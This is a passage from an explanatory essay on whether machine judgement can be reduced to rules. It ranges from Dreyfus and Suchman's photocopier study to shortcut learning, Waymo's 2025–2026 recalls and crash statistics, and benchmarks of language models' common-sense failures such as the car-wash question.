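He also thought their theory left out one of the most useful things people do, combining facts from different sources. Sherlock Holmes knew that a dog had not barked and that the horse's trainer was the dog's master, so he inferred that the trainer had taken the horse. It is hard to see how a person could do this with a separate learned response for each familiar situation. This objection seems right about detective work but less damaging to the brothers' account of chess or cycling.

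### Two people and a photocopier

Most of these arguments rest on thought experiments. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, instead filmed people trying to follow a machine's instructions. Her earlier paper, Suchman (1983), had described the gap between office procedures and the work of carrying them out as a case of the general gap between rules and the situations in which people use them.

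In her best-known study, described in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman chose people who had never used a large photocopier with a computerised help system that its designers meant to be self-explanatory. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because partners have to explain to each other what they think is going on. She gave them jobs known to cause new users trouble and then left them alone.

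The help system began with questions about the job, such as whether the original was bound and how many copies the user wanted. It used the answers to select a plan, then displayed instructions one step at a time. Sensors detected a few events, such as a lid closing or someone pressing a button. After each event, the program worked backwards from the last step of the plan until it found an unmet requirement, then displayed the instructions for that step. It had no record of earlier jobs and could not detect speech or what was printed on a page.

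Suchman transcribed the videotapes into four columns. The first held what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions it could detect. The third recorded what the machine then did or displayed, and the fourth gave the designers' rationale.

One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could not feed a bound document automatically, so they first had to copy its pages on the glass and then put the loose copies through the feeder. The pages came out in the wrong order, so they tried again. They now had the loose copies and no longer needed the journal, but they left the job description unchanged because they saw themselves as still copying a bound document. The table condenses Suchman's record of what followed.

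| Not available to the machine | Available to the machine | What the users saw | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree that they have already copied the journal, and wait for the machine to continue | Nothing | Instructions to raise the lid | A bound original has to go on the glass |
| After eight seconds, one wonders whether the job description is wrong | They select "Change", then "Proceed" | The job description, then the same instructions | The user may want a different job |
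| One suggests raising and lowering the lid so that "it'll think we're done" | The lid opens | Instructions to place the original on the glass | The next step after opening the lid |
| They say they have done what they were supposed to do | The lid closes | Instructions to raise the lid | The lid has to be open |
| They realise that their original is no longer bound | They change "bound" to "No" and proceed | The changed job description | Loose pages can go through the feeder |

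Suchman notes that the attempt to trick the machine would have worked if the users had also opened and closed a smaller cover underneath the lid.

Earlier, the same pair had repeated a job to make the copies smaller, and the system had correctly skipped the steps they had already done. It had no memory of those steps, but the cover was still closed. The designers had assumed that a closed cover meant the document was in place, and this time it was. The same method failed later because no sensor could distinguish a pair who had not started from a pair who had finished the first half.

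Another pair put only the first page of a document of several pages in the feeder. The machine made four copies of that page and reported that the copies were ready. One of them asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who overheard this and knew the copier would have realised that she had misunderstood the procedure, but the machine had no way to detect what she said.

In both cases, the information that would have prevented the confusion is in Suchman's first column. The study therefore supports the claim that the machine had too little access to the situation, which is narrower than the regress argument's conclusion. A system that could hear the users and see the pile of loose pages might have helped them, and nothing in the recordings suggests otherwise. The copier is more like the Nashville school camera, which was too far from the gunman, than the Bath camera, which had a clear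 picture of a pedestrian.

Suchman drew the broader conclusion that plans are more like maps than like programs that control what people do. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can look at the terrain as well. Someone following a plan likewise needs access to the situation it covers. She cites a study by Julie Burke in which instructors helped people assemble a toy water pump. Whether the instructions were spoken or written mattered less than whether the instructor and learner could respond to each other.

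Her study is limited evidence about machines in general, because it covered one copier and only first-time users, and she did not compare the help system with a human helper. She wanted to describe how people make sense of instructions, and the recordings show this very well.

### Three different claims

People who say that judgement cannot be reduced to rules may mean any of these:

- Rules that people write by hand are not enough.
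- No computation of any kind is enough.
- A system needs a body, or a stake in the outcome.

The claim about hand-written rules has the strongest evidence. Expert systems gave absurd advice outside their specialities, and Cyc's staff spent decades writing down common sense without finishing. A hand-written program that coped with a busy street or ordinary conversation as well as a person would refute the claim, but nobody has built one.

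This is still not a proof. In his reply to the Dreyfus brothers, McCarthy pointed out that researchers had stated the problem in the 1950s but only began to formalise default reasoning in the late 1970s, so the lack of a solution by 1986 didn't show that none existed. Hubert Dreyfus agreed in 1992 that nobody had proved this kind of artificial intelligence impossible, but wrote that its supporters had reached a dead end.

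Dreyfus had taken a similar position after the British philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed his book in The New York Review of Books. Williams accepted that early successes had made researchers overconfident, but doubted that much of the old evidence of their failures still mattered. In a letter replying to the review, Dreyfus conceded that a list of failures proves nothing about what is possible. He thought the optimists still had to show how a program could either include the human context or do without it. That was a reasonable demand of people predicting success, but it is not evidence that they would fail.

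### Brains are mechanisms too

Human judgement depends on brains, which are physical objects. If a computer can simulate the relevant physical processes closely enough, it should be able to reproduce the resulting behaviour, including good judgement. This counts against the claim that no computation is enough for good judgement.

Dreyfus accepted most of this in 1972. He wrote that the nervous system presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations describing it. But he thought this gave no support to the researchers he was criticising, because they hoped to program intelligence directly, with symbols and logical operations. Simulating a brain's chemistry would be a different project.

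He also doubted that anyone could do it in practice, citing the physicist Hans Bremermann's estimate that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. That limit rules out some gigantic searches, but it is a poor argument against simulating a brain. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and even very detailed simulations that have been proposed would need far less computing than the limit allows.

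To rescue the claim, someone would have to find a brain process that affects judgement and that no computer can simulate. The British physicist Roger Penrose has proposed one that involves quantum gravity, but most neuroscientists are unconvinced. Evidence against the claim could come from simulated brains that behave like real ones. In 2024, researchers used a map of a fruit fly's brain to build a simple computer model that correctly predicted which nerve cells take part in some feeding and grooming responses. These responses are much simpler than human judgement, so the result is only weak evidence.

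Whether a perfect simulation would understand anything is a separate question. It is important in the philosophy of mind, but a camera that never fined pedestrians would be equally useful either way.

### Did neural networks prove Dreyfus right?

Neural networks seem to offer a way round the regress, because they learn from examples without anyone writing the rules. Hubert Dreyfus welcomed them. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) presented networks as the revival of a rival approach from the 1950s. In his 1992 introduction, Hubert Dreyfus admitted that the brothers' earlier suggestion, that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, had not been convincing. Networks gave them a better answer to critics who asked what could produce intelligence if not symbols and rules.

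On this reading, the success of trained systems supports Dreyfus. He had argued for decades that experts respond to whole situations without working through a list of features, and the systems that eventually recognised images and used language well were not built from such lists.

But a trained network is also made of rules. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs *x* by stored numbers *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and passes on the total if it is positive:

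*output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

After training, a network's stored numbers stay fixed, and an ordinary digital computer carries out the arithmetic exactly, so the network follows what Turing called laws of behaviour. These differ from rules of conduct because nobody can read through millions of such numbers and find an instruction like "stop at red lights". If a network shows good judgement, then fixed rules can produce judgement that nobody can write down as advice.

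This counts against the broader argument of the 1972 book, in which Dreyfus claimed that the assumption behind artificial intelligence, correctly understood, was a reason to think it impossible. He also gave the sentence "The idea is in the pen", which is clear to people who are discussing promising authors. Current language models interpret it easily. His prediction about a machine with rules for which objects fit into which kinds of pen still looks sound. But he also doubted that a digital computer could ever reproduce people's everyday use of language, and that more general doubt no longer looks sound.

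McCarthy was also partly right. He had complained that the brothers' theory gave no role to the fact that people communicate mainly in declarative sentences. Language models learn a great deal from such sentences, though not by the logical deduction he favoured.

The Dreyfus brothers had a reservation about neural networks that still applies despite the networks' success. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, a network can extend its examples to new situations in many ways, only some of which will seem sensible to people. The brothers argued that a network would need human needs and emotions, and something like a human body, to generalise as people do.

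### Bodies and stakes

Dreyfus's 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, already contained the idea that intelligence needs a body. He complained that philosophers from Plato to Descartes had treated the body as an obstacle to reason, and that computer scientists were following them. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had answered some of Dreyfus's earlier articles in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo whose preface has a section called "The Metaphysics of Ping-Pong". Papert thought that what a computer-controlled arm could do was a question for engineers, not philosophers. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people of varying ability, which suggests that he was right about that question.

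Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied*, accepted Dreyfus's predictions but thought he had overrated the body and underrated society. His example was Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had hardly used her hands, but she spoke fluently and knew a great deal from books read to her. Collins argued that if she could learn so much about the world through talk, then taking part in a society's language matters more than having a typical body. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body with feelings, which other people could move around in the world.

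Her case shows that a person can acquire a lot of common sense without much physical skill, but it can't settle whether something with no body could do the same. Language models are a more direct test, because many of them learned mostly from text. Correct answers to practical questions weaken the claim that a body is necessary, but failures are harder to interpret, since they could result from the lack of a body or from poor training. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving otherwise similar systems either physical experience or more text, then testing them in unfamiliar situations.

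The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith put more weight on having a stake. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished judgment from reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarises his sense of judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. According to a review in *Philosophy Now*, he thought that more computing power would not close the gap, because the problem was how algorithms engage with the world. He applied the same criticism to deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

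Smith would say that the Bath camera reckoned well enough to produce a registration but had no commitment to the fact that a registration is supposed to belong to a vehicle. The council employee who laughed at the picture had that commitment. This describes the difference between them well, but commitment may not be what the camera lacked, because a program that looked for a vehicle around the characters would have avoided the fine without it.

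Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If judgement is defined as requiring ethical commitment, no record of good decisions could show that a machine has it. The claim is testable if it means that systems without a stake in the outcome will keep making mistakes that people avoid. But having a stake doesn't reliably give people good judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado believed their own lives were in danger, which may have made them quicker to accept the computer's mistake.

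## Does learning from data solve the problem? Driverless taxis as a test

Developers who train a system on examples don't have to list the exceptions in advance, which is a large part of why they train systems for tasks like driving in city traffic. Driverless taxis are a good test of this approach because they encounter whatever happens on a public road, and American regulators publish many of their mistakes.

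### Learning instead of listing

A programmer could write "stop if a school bus has its red lights flashing". To train a system instead, developers collect recordings of many drives and attach the right answers, which may be labels such as "stopped school bus" or simply what a good driver did next. The neural network starts with arbitrary stored numbers and gives arbitrary answers. The learning procedure measures how wrong the answers are, changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this millions of times. It is looking for the numbers *w* that make the average error over *N* examples as small as possible:

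*E(w) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N*

Here *e₁* is the error on the first example, *e₂* the error on the second, and so on.

A network trained this way can recognise a bus at dusk, half hidden by a tree, even though nobody wrote a rule about trees. But the formula contains nothing about children or why drivers stop for buses. A low average error is a proxy for driving well, much as, at Warsaw, compressed shock absorbers were a proxy for having landed. The network also produces an answer for every input, even one unlike any of its examples, because the arithmetic works on any numbers.

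### Stars, moons and X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers in the training data but is not what the task depends on. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network classified them by position and got them wrong.

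A more serious version of this problem had already appeared in medicine in 2018, when John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. About a third of the patients at one had pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred at another. The networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and knowing the hospital was enough to make a good guess at the diagnosis. Networks trained on images from both places did noticeably worse on images from a third.

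These networks were small or narrowly trained by the standards of December 2026, and developers have since removed many shortcuts by using more varied data. Shortcuts are still hard to detect with an ordinary test, because developers usually test on data set aside from the same collection, where the shortcuts also work.

### Four rules for one bus

Even without an obvious shortcut, the examples may not determine what the system learns. Suppose that in every training example, a school bus has both its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, or neither. At least four rules then fit the data perfectly.

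| Lights flashing | Arm out | Stop if lights flash | Stop if arm is out | Stop if both | Stop if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| No | No | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Yes | No | Stop | Go | Go | Stop |
| No | Yes | Go | Stop | Go | Stop |

The rules give different answers only for buses that the training data did not include, such as one with a broken arm. As with the conditions on the water tank, *k* yes-or-no features give 2ᵏ combinations. If the examples cover only two of them, a rule can give either answer for each of the others, so 2 to the power (2ᵏ − 2) rules fit the examples. For five features, that is more than a billion. Learning procedures favour some of these rules over others, often the simpler ones, but the simplest rule may be wrong.

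In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that this happens in practice. They trained the same image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random starting point. The 50 versions scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on pictures with altered contrast or coarse pixels. A developer who looked only at the standard test would have no reason to prefer one version to another.

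### The long tail

More data helps with both problems, but some situations, which engineers call the long tail, are so rare that even a huge collection may not include them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation on the roads, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. The chance that a given kind never appears in *m* hundred million miles of recordings is about *e⁻ᵐ*.

| Miles recorded | Kinds never seen | How often a car meets one of them |
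|---|---|---|
| 100 million | About 3,700 | Every 27,000 miles |
| 200 million | About 1,350 | Every 74,000 miles |
| 300 million | About 500 | Every 200,000 miles |
| 500 million | About 70 | Every 1.5 million miles |

With 100 million miles of recordings, a fleet driving three million miles a week would still meet about 110 unfamiliar situations in that week.

The table understates the problem in some respects. Real situations are not all equally rare, and the rarest will still be missing from the data after 500 million miles. A system may also need many examples of a situation before it learns the right response. But the table overstates the problem in other respects, because an unfamiliar situation often resembles a familiar one closely enough for the usual response to work, and developers can simulate the rare situations they think of.

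### Three hundred million miles

The same arithmetic limits what a road test can prove. If a car fails on average *p* times per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is about *e⁻ᵖⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* miles with no failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a car fails less than once in 100 million miles, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without failing. One failure raises the required distance to about 474 million miles.

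A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would need to drive roughly that far to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation in 2016 and arrived at 275 million miles, which they said would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about twelve and a half years.

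That distance is now within reach. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, according to company figures in SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* But the formula assumes that the same system drives every mile and that future miles resemble past ones. Waymo updates its software and expands to new cities and faster roads. Miles driven before an update are weak evidence about faults it introduces.

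The formula also needs a value for *n*. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since their launch in mid-2025, but the claim is hard to assess without knowing how many miles they have driven. Jacobs explains in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that American companies have to report crashes but not how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which is one reason its record is the most useful to study.

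### Five recalls

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls over how its cars drove. Because Waymo owns all the cars, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they may go. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the last two each appeared to cover the company's entire driverless fleet.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy as of early December 2026 |
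|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update, under federal review |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater, then drove in | Fixed, according to Waymo |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update, but incursions resumed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
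| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could move off after an officer had stopped them | Software update |

Other failures did not lead to one of these recalls, such as the cars that shut down during a San Francisco power cut.

A car can go wrong in these situations by failing to perceive something, by misinterpreting it, or by interpreting it correctly but prioritizing the wrong goal. Better sensors or more labelled pictures would help mainly with perception. Waymo's filings often show which of these happened, but not whether the fault came from a trained component or from hand-written code. The cases therefore test learning as companies use it, combined with hand-written rules.

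### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. According to Texas Public Radio, the flood washed the car off the road.

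The car had detected the water and the software had identified it as a possible danger, but the software chose the wrong action. Slowing down is right for a puddle but not for a torrent, which requires stopping. If the software could not distinguish them, slowing may have been a compromise, though the filing does not explain the choice. A sensible person with the same doubt would stop, because stopping for a puddle only delays the trip by a few minutes, while driving into a torrent can be fatal.

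Human drivers make this mistake too. More than half of flood drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into the water. The case still counts as a common-sense failure because the test is what a competent person would see.

On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* quotes a spokesperson calling the problem "an area of improvement". The limits were evidently not enough at first, because CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May over cars entering flooded streets. By October the company said it had fixed the problem.

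### Between the cones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones that the authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

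In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. The software may have missed the signs, or detected them without working out what they meant. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the cause was prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Some cars may therefore have recognised the zone and driven in to avoid something else, but the filing does not give a number.

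The June update addressed both possible causes. It made the cars recognize construction zones better, give the zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The last three incidents came after Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway service elsewhere.

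The ban also followed an odder incident on 6 November, when a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In a "traffic break", patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to stop anyone overtaking, usually to make room for work on the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that he was confused the first time he met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind because police swerving across the road with their lights on clearly did not want him to pass.

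Hogan didn't know the rule, but he could use situational judgement to guess the officers' purpose. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass the patrol cars. It presumably detected them, since it steered round them, but may have treated them as slow traffic. Waymo has not published an explanation detailed enough to confirm this.

### A bus that seemed to be in a hurry

The school bus failure has the clearest explanation. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had caused no known trouble at school bus stops until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software with a different method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive off to clear the road.

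The car detected the bus and usually responded correctly at first. The new prediction method then misinterpreted the situation, and the software prioritised keeping out of the way over staying still for the children. The car would have stayed where it was if either step had been done correctly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the extended stop arm. There were no collisions, but police issued 12 citations for this behaviour before Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November.

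Cars kept passing school buses after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly told it that the bus's signals were not active. The car's mistake looked the same as in the autumn but had a different cause, so even a perfect fix for the earlier fault would not have prevented it.

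Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Surveys of American school bus drivers suggest that vehicles pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. The driverless cars differed in that they often stopped correctly before passing.

NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it was examining whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made major improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is true, later fixes may have worked where the first did not, although schools were on summer holiday for some of those months.

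### An officer out of sight

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and once the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. A federal record reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* appears to describe the same crash. It places the crash in Austin, gives the car's speed as 8 mph, and lists damage but no injuries.

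The car perceived the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but a few seconds later it misinterpreted the empty junction as permission to go. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an instruction when the person giving it was temporarily hidden. Any learner driver knows that an order to stop still applies when a lorry drives in front of the officer, and an instructor would hardly think to mention it.

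Across the five recalls, only the construction cases may involve a failure to recognise what was there. The cars detected the water, the buses and the officer, but then did the wrong thing. This is some evidence that better sensors would not solve the problem. However, the filings are brief, and Waymo chose how to describe its own faults.

### Fewer crashes

Recalls show what went wrong, but not how often cars crash. The best independent comparison of crash rates is *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years.

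Companies have to report even minor bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore read the description of each Waymo crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This method depends on their judgement and may slightly favour the human drivers, because some people don't report crashes that they should.

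According to Claims Journal (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but over very few miles. Across all four cities, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers. According to a comment on the study in Claims Journal, the cars had never run off the road into trees, as people sometimes do.

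Jacobs lists some reasons for caution. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to do less harm. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the study does not show that the cars outperform a sober, alert driver. The study also ends before Waymo opened its freeway service, so it provides no evidence about the roads where the construction incidents happened.

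Most of the peer-reviewed comparisons come from Waymo itself. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than a human benchmark. SlashGear reports that Waymo's newest figures, to June 2026, are 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with serious injury or worse. Waymo's own calculations broadly agree with the IIHS result, and the difference from human drivers is large enough that the problems Jacobs lists are unlikely to account for all of it on city streets.

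### Fewer crashes, stranger mistakes

A driverless fleet can crash much less often than people do and still make mistakes that few people make, because a crash rate combines every kind of error. At the IIHS rates, human drivers would have about 41 crashes over 10 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 13. Suppose, for illustration, that absurd mistakes cause 0.1 of the human crashes and 2 of Waymo's. Waymo's cars would then have 20 times as many crashes from absurd mistakes, but less than a third as many crashes overall, because they avoid those caused by drinking, texting or falling asleep.

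Most of the recalled behaviour doesn't appear in crash statistics. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions, which is reassuring but weak evidence of safety. If each incursion had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen about 5% of the time. Eleven incidents are therefore too few to rule out a collision risk that would be far too high for anyone working behind the cones.

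The total number of people hurt is arguably what matters most for the public as a whole, and by that measure replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars on city streets looks like a clear gain. But particular people can still face a risk that doesn't show up in an average. Construction workers rely on cars staying out of a closed lane, and children getting off a bus rely on traffic staying still. They can watch for a drunk driver swerving, but a car that has stopped properly gives no warning before it starts again.

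Unlike human drivers, driverless taxis also share software, so many cars can make the same mistake. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably get it right. The seven Waymos that entered construction lanes on 18 May were all running the same driving system. Shared software also makes mistakes faster to correct than in human drivers, since one good update improves every car.

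### Is the tail getting shorter?

Supporters can fairly argue that these are the problems of a system that is still learning. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Waymo traced the first school bus fault within weeks. It also says it has fixed the flooding problem, and no report of another flooded car has appeared in the first days of December.

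The freeway record is less encouraging. Waymo had recent examples of the failure, a software update aimed at it and months of further driving, but the cars still entered closed lanes. Construction zones are not especially rare, but each has its own arrangement of cones, signs, lorries and people, so the next one can differ from the hundreds a system has already encountered.

Waymo's first remedies also looked a lot like the lists that learning was supposed to replace. For flooding, its staff marked roads and weather for the cars to avoid. The June update added an instruction to slow down in a possible construction zone. By the end of November, the company's only remedy for closed lanes was to keep its driverless taxis off freeways altogether as an interim measure.

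## Why do strong language models miss obvious conditions?

Most of the driverless taxis' mistakes involved something their sensors had detected, but a language model often has to infer a requirement that people leave unstated because they take it for granted. One such requirement became famous in February 2026.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon. A user who wanted to wash a car asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

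Within days, Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose "drive" on a single try. Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five answered correctly every time.

| Right answers in ten tries | Number of models |
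|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

General ability did not reliably predict which models answered correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right all ten times, while GPT-5.2, which Wunderlich counts as top-tier, was wrong all ten times. The reasons given in most wrong answers were that 50 metres is a short walk and that walking saves fuel. A few wrong answers partly recognised that the car was needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might need the car but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

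Some right answers came with equally odd reasoning. On its first try, Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving and argued that walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but chose walking each time.

When the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people for Opper, only 71.5% said "drive". The models' answer is probably still a common-sense failure, even though nearly three in ten people also said "walk". The people in the survey were choosing between two buttons about an imaginary car, and many were presumably not paying much attention. A driver who actually had a dirty car to wash would hardly leave it behind.

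### Newer models, newer questions

Nobody appears to have published results from the 53-model test for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Such results would prove little, because the question is now so well known that the answer may be in the models' training data.

New questions of the same kind are more informative. Li and colleagues tested the July 2026 versions of ten models. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models said "drive" only 46% of the time. Across all the questions in which an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time, although two of the ten models were almost never wrong. Companies have released much stronger models since July, so these figures are probably out of date for the best ones.

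Scores on broader tests have risen quickly. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers, such as whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or phone the provider. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 39.7% correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 70.7%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, reached 80.3%. Questions about an object that has to be present were among the hardest of the 20 kinds, with only 40% of answers correct across the eight models.

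SimpleBench is an older and better-known set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers the whole set five times and its score is the average. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software company's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human baseline of 83.7%, and GPT-6 Astra just below it at 83.6%. The introduction on SimpleBench's own website is evidently older, since it still gives the top score as 81.9%, for an earlier Claude Fable.

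The human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, chance could easily move the average by four or five points in either direction. The best models now score three points higher than these nine people, but that doesn't show that they do better than people in general.

### Right once, wrong the next time

A model that answers a question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow. GPT-5, for example, got the car wash question wrong in three tries out of ten. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, tests 18 models for this kind of unreliability, using 544 prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon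 sign, and a variant might ask about the second letter instead.

Most benchmarks report how often a single answer is right, and by that measure the top five models scored 96% to 98%. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, in which a model has to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

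An example with invented numbers shows why the two measures differ. Suppose two models each get 97% of single answers right. The first always fails the same 3% of prompts, while the second has a 3% chance of failing any prompt each time it answers. If a tester asks every prompt four times, the first model gives four right answers on 97% of the prompts, but the second does so on only about 89%, because 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885. The second model is also harder to work with, because a user can learn which prompts the first one fails, but the second may fail a prompt it passed earlier.

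The real models looked more like the second one. When one success in repeated tries counted as a pass, the top five models passed every family, so they could evidently do the tasks but did not succeed every time.

These scores don't measure how often models make simple errors in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in May or June 2026 and the failure looked absurd. Only four of the exam's 136 families are about common sense and basic physics, and two are about cause and effect. Many of the others involve arithmetic, following instructions exactly or looking closely at a picture. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress by the leading models over the previous six months and invites the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong.

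### Mostly in pictures

In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text.

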